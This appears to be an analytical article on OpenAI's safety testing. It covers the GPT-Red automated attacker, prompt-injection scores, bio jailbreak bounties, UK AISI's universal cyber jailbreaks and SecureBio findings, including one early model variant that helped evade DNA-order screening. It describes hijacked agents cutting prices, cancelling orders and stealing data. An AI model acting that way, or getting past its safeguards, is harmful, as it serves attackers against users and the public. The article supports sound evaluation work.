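Another test used a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which was told to attack but had no special training for it. GPT-Red stole data from a coding agent in more scenarios and used less text. This suggests that the special training helped, though the comparison covered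 only ten scenarios.

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red, which it keeps internal, to train GPT-5.6, and it had trained each model since GPT-5.3 against earlier versions of the attacker. One class of direct injection discovered by an early version of GPT-Red worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI reported that the training had not reduced the model's general abilities or made it more likely to refuse legitimate requests, but the announcement included no scores for either claim.

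It is harder to establish how much of the improvement comes from GPT-Red, because the announcement compares successive releases, which differ in other ways. In the GPT-5.6 card, scores on an older test of injections in connected apps rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.971 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI started training its production models against these attackers only with GPT-5.3, so that jump must have had another cause. On a harder test covering search and function calls, the score rose from 0.568 for GPT-5.2 to 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red and its precursors may well have contributed to those later gains.

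### Two sets of results for Astra

OpenAI continued this training with Astra. It dropped both older tests from Astra's card because recent models had scored near the maximum on them, and it now relies on GPT-Red for its internal evaluations. Astra withstood 99.99% of direct injections, which attack the instruction hierarchy, and 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% of indirect injections for GPT-5.6 Sol.

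Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack, got less favorable results. It used 1,810 selected attacks from its own prompt-injection arena, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The attacks tried to make an agent take harmful actions, such as stealing data or moving money without permission. Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that the chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

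The results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI's score is an average over single attempts, while Gray Swan's measures how often a persistent attacker succeeds at least once. As with jailbreaks, a model can have a high average and still do poorly over many attempts. OpenAI used the stricter, at-least-once measure when it reported that GPT-Red had broken GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios. The equivalent figure for Astra would be more informative than 99.79%.

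The number of attempts doesn't explain the whole difference. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, as in OpenAI's test, and attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's figure for Astra is 8.5%, almost three times as high, and its attacks would have to work on roughly 0.6% of attempts or more to reach it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation from OpenAI's figure gives 44%, well above Gray Swan's estimate of 27.0%.

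Astra did worse against Gray Swan's attacks than its GPT-Red score would suggest, and Sol did better. Astra may have had more training against attacks like GPT-Red's, in which case OpenAI's test would exaggerate its lead. The two tests also use different scenarios, which could produce the same pattern. OpenAI describes the Astra version that Gray Swan tested as "safeguards-enabled" without explaining the term, so some of the improvement may come from something other than the model's training. Even so, a fall from 27.0% to 8.5% on another organisation's attacks is good evidence that Astra is harder to hijack.

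Neither test measures how well Astra would resist an attacker who tailored attacks to it. Gray Swan's attacks came from rounds held by April 2026, before OpenAI released either model, so their creators could not have adapted them to the finished Astra. GPT-Red does adapt during an attack, but OpenAI had already trained its models to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use. The Attacker Moves Second, a 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers, found that attackers who adapt to a defence can often break it even when it has done well against fixed attacks. OpenAI could run a harder test by training GPT-Red further against the finished Astra, without training Astra any further, and reporting the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually succeeds.

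## Attacks by bounty hunters, contractors and independent testers

OpenAI also lets outsiders attack its models, because they may try attacks that its own staff and automated tests would miss. These testers have included bounty hunters, security contractors, a British government institute and OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

### The biology bounties

In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. For this prize, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required one prompt that got the model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety, starting from a new chat. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would win $10,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial success.

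OpenAI invited biology red-teamers it already trusted and took applications from people with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants submitted a brief summary of their track record and a 150-word plan. Everyone OpenAI accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), which followed in September, had the same prizes and confidentiality terms. It added a rule that a prompt could not win if it triggered OpenAI's moderation, even if it got the answers.

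OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, kept the $25,000 prize but cut the number of questions to five. It restricted testing to Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool, and no longer listed a prize for using several prompts. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and raised the top prize to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 was to end on 27 July.

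Passing five questions is easier than passing ten equally hard ones. A prompt with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all ten about 35% of the time and all five about 59% of the time. But OpenAI keeps the questions private, so outsiders can't tell whether the newer ones are harder.

OpenAI does not appear to have published results or named a winner for any round. Perhaps nobody won, or perhaps a winner kept quiet, as the agreement requires, while OpenAI fixed the flaw.

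Even if OpenAI confirmed that nobody had claimed the prize, readers could conclude little without knowing how many teams had made serious attempts. If each team had a 5% chance of success, 10 teams would all fail about 60% of the time, but 100 teams would all fail only about 0.6% of the time. An unclaimed prize after 100 attempts would therefore be good evidence that the true chance was lower than 5%. A claimed prize would prove that a universal jailbreak existed at the time, though OpenAI might have blocked it since.

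OpenAI could publish the number of entrants, the best score and whether it paid a bounty, all without revealing any winning prompts. The secrecy also matters because OpenAI has no equivalent public scheme. It excludes jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty and directs researchers to the private campaigns instead.

### The exchange with Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of the models' external safeguards so they would not interfere with the tests. OpenAI (2025) published its results in August, comparing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with two of its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

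The Claude models did well on OpenAI's tests of the instruction hierarchy. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores when users tried to extract a password from the system message. On a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. They also did slightly better than o3 when a user tried to persuade the model to ignore its system message. However, red-teamers had found those last attacks using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed them unchanged on Claude. That gave Claude an advantage, much like the one Astra had on jailbreaks written for its predecessors.

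The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on jailbreak resistance. OpenAI used 60 questions from its version of StrongREJECT, each with about 20 variations, and scored the models on the most effective 10% of attacks. Its researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap between the two companies' reasoning models came from autograder errors. The autograder tended to score blunt refusals correctly but to mark answers as failures when the model declined more subtly or redirected the user to something lawful. These errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 still did clearly worse than the reasoning models after OpenAI accounted for the errors.

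OpenAI also ran a maths-tutor test like the one in the o1 system card. o3 and o4-mini did very well, as did Sonnet 4 with reasoning off, which beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. Reasoning therefore doesn't always make a model harder to trick, though OpenAI's reasoning models generally did better than its other models.

Anthropic's half of the exchange focused more on how the models might behave in extreme situations than on jailbreak scores. According to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, o3 appeared better aligned than Opus 4, but OpenAI's other three models often behaved more worryingly than both Claude models. OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic had found room for improvement in how OpenAI's models respond to people seeking help with misuse.

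Developers usually test their own models on private prompts with private graders, so scores from different companies can't be compared. The exchange is valuable because it tested both companies' models on the same prompts with the same grader. OpenAI still warned against sweeping conclusions, since it knew its own models better and had different access to Claude. If autograder errors can create most of a gap between two companies' models, they may also account for small differences between OpenAI models in its system cards.

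Developers have not routinely included such comparisons in their system cards. In *GPT-5.6*, written almost a year later about that model's card, Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's models, and ideally Google's as well. Without that, he wrote, a reader often sees a score and thinks, "well, is that good?"

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has produced the most damaging findings on OpenAI's safeguards. It began attacking prototypes of the safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in May 2025, and the two teams met about weekly until GPT-5 came out in August. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes and others to action under OpenAI's policies.

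UK AISI took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak against the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI for a final check had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify that the fixes worked.

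OpenAI had other evidence about the final version. It reported that the launch safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its campaigns with outside red-teamers. In biology, persistent expert attackers could make the model itself fail, but the monitor identified the most serious jailbreaks. These results show that the safeguards stopped particular attacks OpenAI already knew about. They can't replace UK AISI's missing check, because a skilled team might have found a way around the fixes.

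OpenAI and UK AISI went through several rounds of attacks and fixes on GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 card that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round so far, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and they didn't appear to make the model less capable on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

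Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June 2026 and continuing for over a month. OpenAI wrote that it had mitigated everything they found before launch. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, and OpenAI eventually blocked the best attack the search found. UK AISI's results suggest that there were more vulnerabilities to find than a reader might infer from the contractors' work and the automated search alone.

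Unlike an ordinary attacker, UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each message. A criminal with a normal account would probably need much longer than a few hours and might be banned while trying. The results show that the safeguards had serious weaknesses, but not how quickly a real attacker would find them.

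### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

For Astra, OpenAI again hired four private red-teaming organisations. They attacked the model through a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI reported that none of them found a jailbreak that met its criteria. To assess a jailbreak, OpenAI measured how much forbidden help it unlocked, and then how much of the model's ability remained. An attack that unlocked very little, or that badly damaged the model's performance, might not count. OpenAI does not say how many attacks fell short of the criteria.

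OpenAI's own red-teamers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, even with its safeguards on. They could see the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which made the search easier. OpenAI added mitigations for those attacks. It also retried old jailbreaks, and the cyber ones no longer produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. The old jailbreaks had worked before, so their failure is better evidence of progress than the contractors' failure to find anything.

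The card's section on jailbreak red-teaming describes no test of Astra by UK AISI. Contractors also attacked GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but UK AISI still broke the cyber safeguards of both. The contractors' result for Astra is encouraging, but it doesn't show that UK AISI would have failed too.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards in place. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark mixes hazardous biology questions with harmless ones and checks which ones the system refuses. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99% for Sol.

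The protected system did not refuse about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, although four teams of experts had failed to find a qualifying jailbreak. These results can both be true because the contractors were looking for a reusable method of getting a lot of seriously harmful help, while SecureBio was checking whether the system refused its own list of questions. SecureBio may also have a stricter standard than OpenAI for what should be refused. Astra's answers may have varied a great deal in how dangerous they were, a point SecureBio had made in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol.

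The difference in scoring also helps explain why 82.9% is so far below the 99.8% OpenAI reported for Astra's safe answers to severe biology prompts. OpenAI's figure counts a partly helpful answer as a success if it stays within policy. BioTIER counts a "soft" refusal as a success only if the answer gives nothing of substance. A cautious general explanation could therefore pass OpenAI's test and fail SecureBio's.

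### The GPT-6.2 regression

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The company reported regressions in the model's resistance to jailbreaks and adjusted the model's refusal boundaries. Before the launch, SecureBio had found a related problem when it tested the model with different combinations of safeguards.

One of SecureBio's benchmarks measures whether an agent can get around the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request on it, even with OpenAI's biology classifiers turned off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of GPT-6.2 refused almost none:

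| GPT-6.2 configuration | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Early variant, classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant, classifiers off | 100% |
| Full production safeguards (three configurations) | 100% |

The model could also do the task. With no biological safeguards, it scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The early variant sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepted that this could reduce the direct risk but warned that the same help might work for a dangerous sequence.

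SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. It received updated configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. With production safeguards on, the system blocked every request, so ordinary users would not have got this help unless they also found a way past the classifiers.

A test of the complete product would have missed the problem because the classifiers hid it. The model's own refusals still matter, as SecureBio pointed out, since an attacker might get past the classifiers or OpenAI might turn them off for trusted users. In OpenAI's CyberGym experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, a test of the model alone would have missed most of the protection.

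The repair was fast, but the rise from 2.1% to 100% is hard to interpret because SecureBio measured it on the same benchmark that had revealed the fault, after telling OpenAI about it. The new score could mean that OpenAI restored the model's caution across biology, or that it fixed little more than this type of request. The test also measured refusals of a hazardous task, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI reversed the regressions in jailbreak resistance.

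### How independent are the tests?

Engadget objected that OpenAI runs the tests for its Safety Evaluations Hub and chooses what to share. A weaker form of this objection applies to outside testing. Outsiders carry out the attacks, but OpenAI usually decides who they are, what they can see and how long they have, and often what counts as a success.

OpenAI's choices have limited what some of these tests could show. UK AISI attacked GPT-5.5 with malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied, and couldn't complete the final check because the version OpenAI provided had a fault. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, on versions slightly different from the one OpenAI released, and didn't systematically test whether jailbreaks could defeat its safeguards. The contractors who tested Astra found nothing that met the criteria OpenAI had set. They have worked with OpenAI over several launches, which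 gives them useful experience but also a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

OpenAI has a strong reply in the access it gives its testers, who see far more of the safeguards than an attacker could. This probably helps them find flaws they would otherwise miss. OpenAI also gave a government institute the exact wording of its policies, which a company that only wanted good results would not do.

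OpenAI's second reply, that it fixes flaws before release, is weaker. It did so for everything the contractors found in GPT-5.6, and it repaired GPT-6.2's refusals on SecureBio's task. But UK AISI could not confirm the fixes for GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.6, UK AISI kept finding new universal jailbreaks after OpenAI had dealt with earlier ones, so blocking a particular jailbreak may leave the underlying weakness in place.

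OpenAI can also point out that it publishes unfavorable findings, including UK AISI's on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, in its own system cards. SecureBio published its own account of GPT-6.2 and reviewed its work against a published standard for independent assessments. It kept control of its methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. The bounties are much less open because participants can't discuss their results.

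If OpenAI's control over testing distorts the results, it most likely makes the safeguards look better than they are. There is therefore little reason to doubt UK AISI's universal jailbreaks or SecureBio's 2.1%, which OpenAI would have preferred not to see. Reports that testers found nothing deserve more caution, especially when OpenAI set the criteria and doesn't say how many attacks nearly met them.

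Outside auditors could provide a further check. An audit of internal controls could confirm that OpenAI followed its own procedures, but it might not rerun any jailbreak tests. To check the reported figures, auditors would need access to the private prompts, the graders and the attacks that OpenAI decided not to count.
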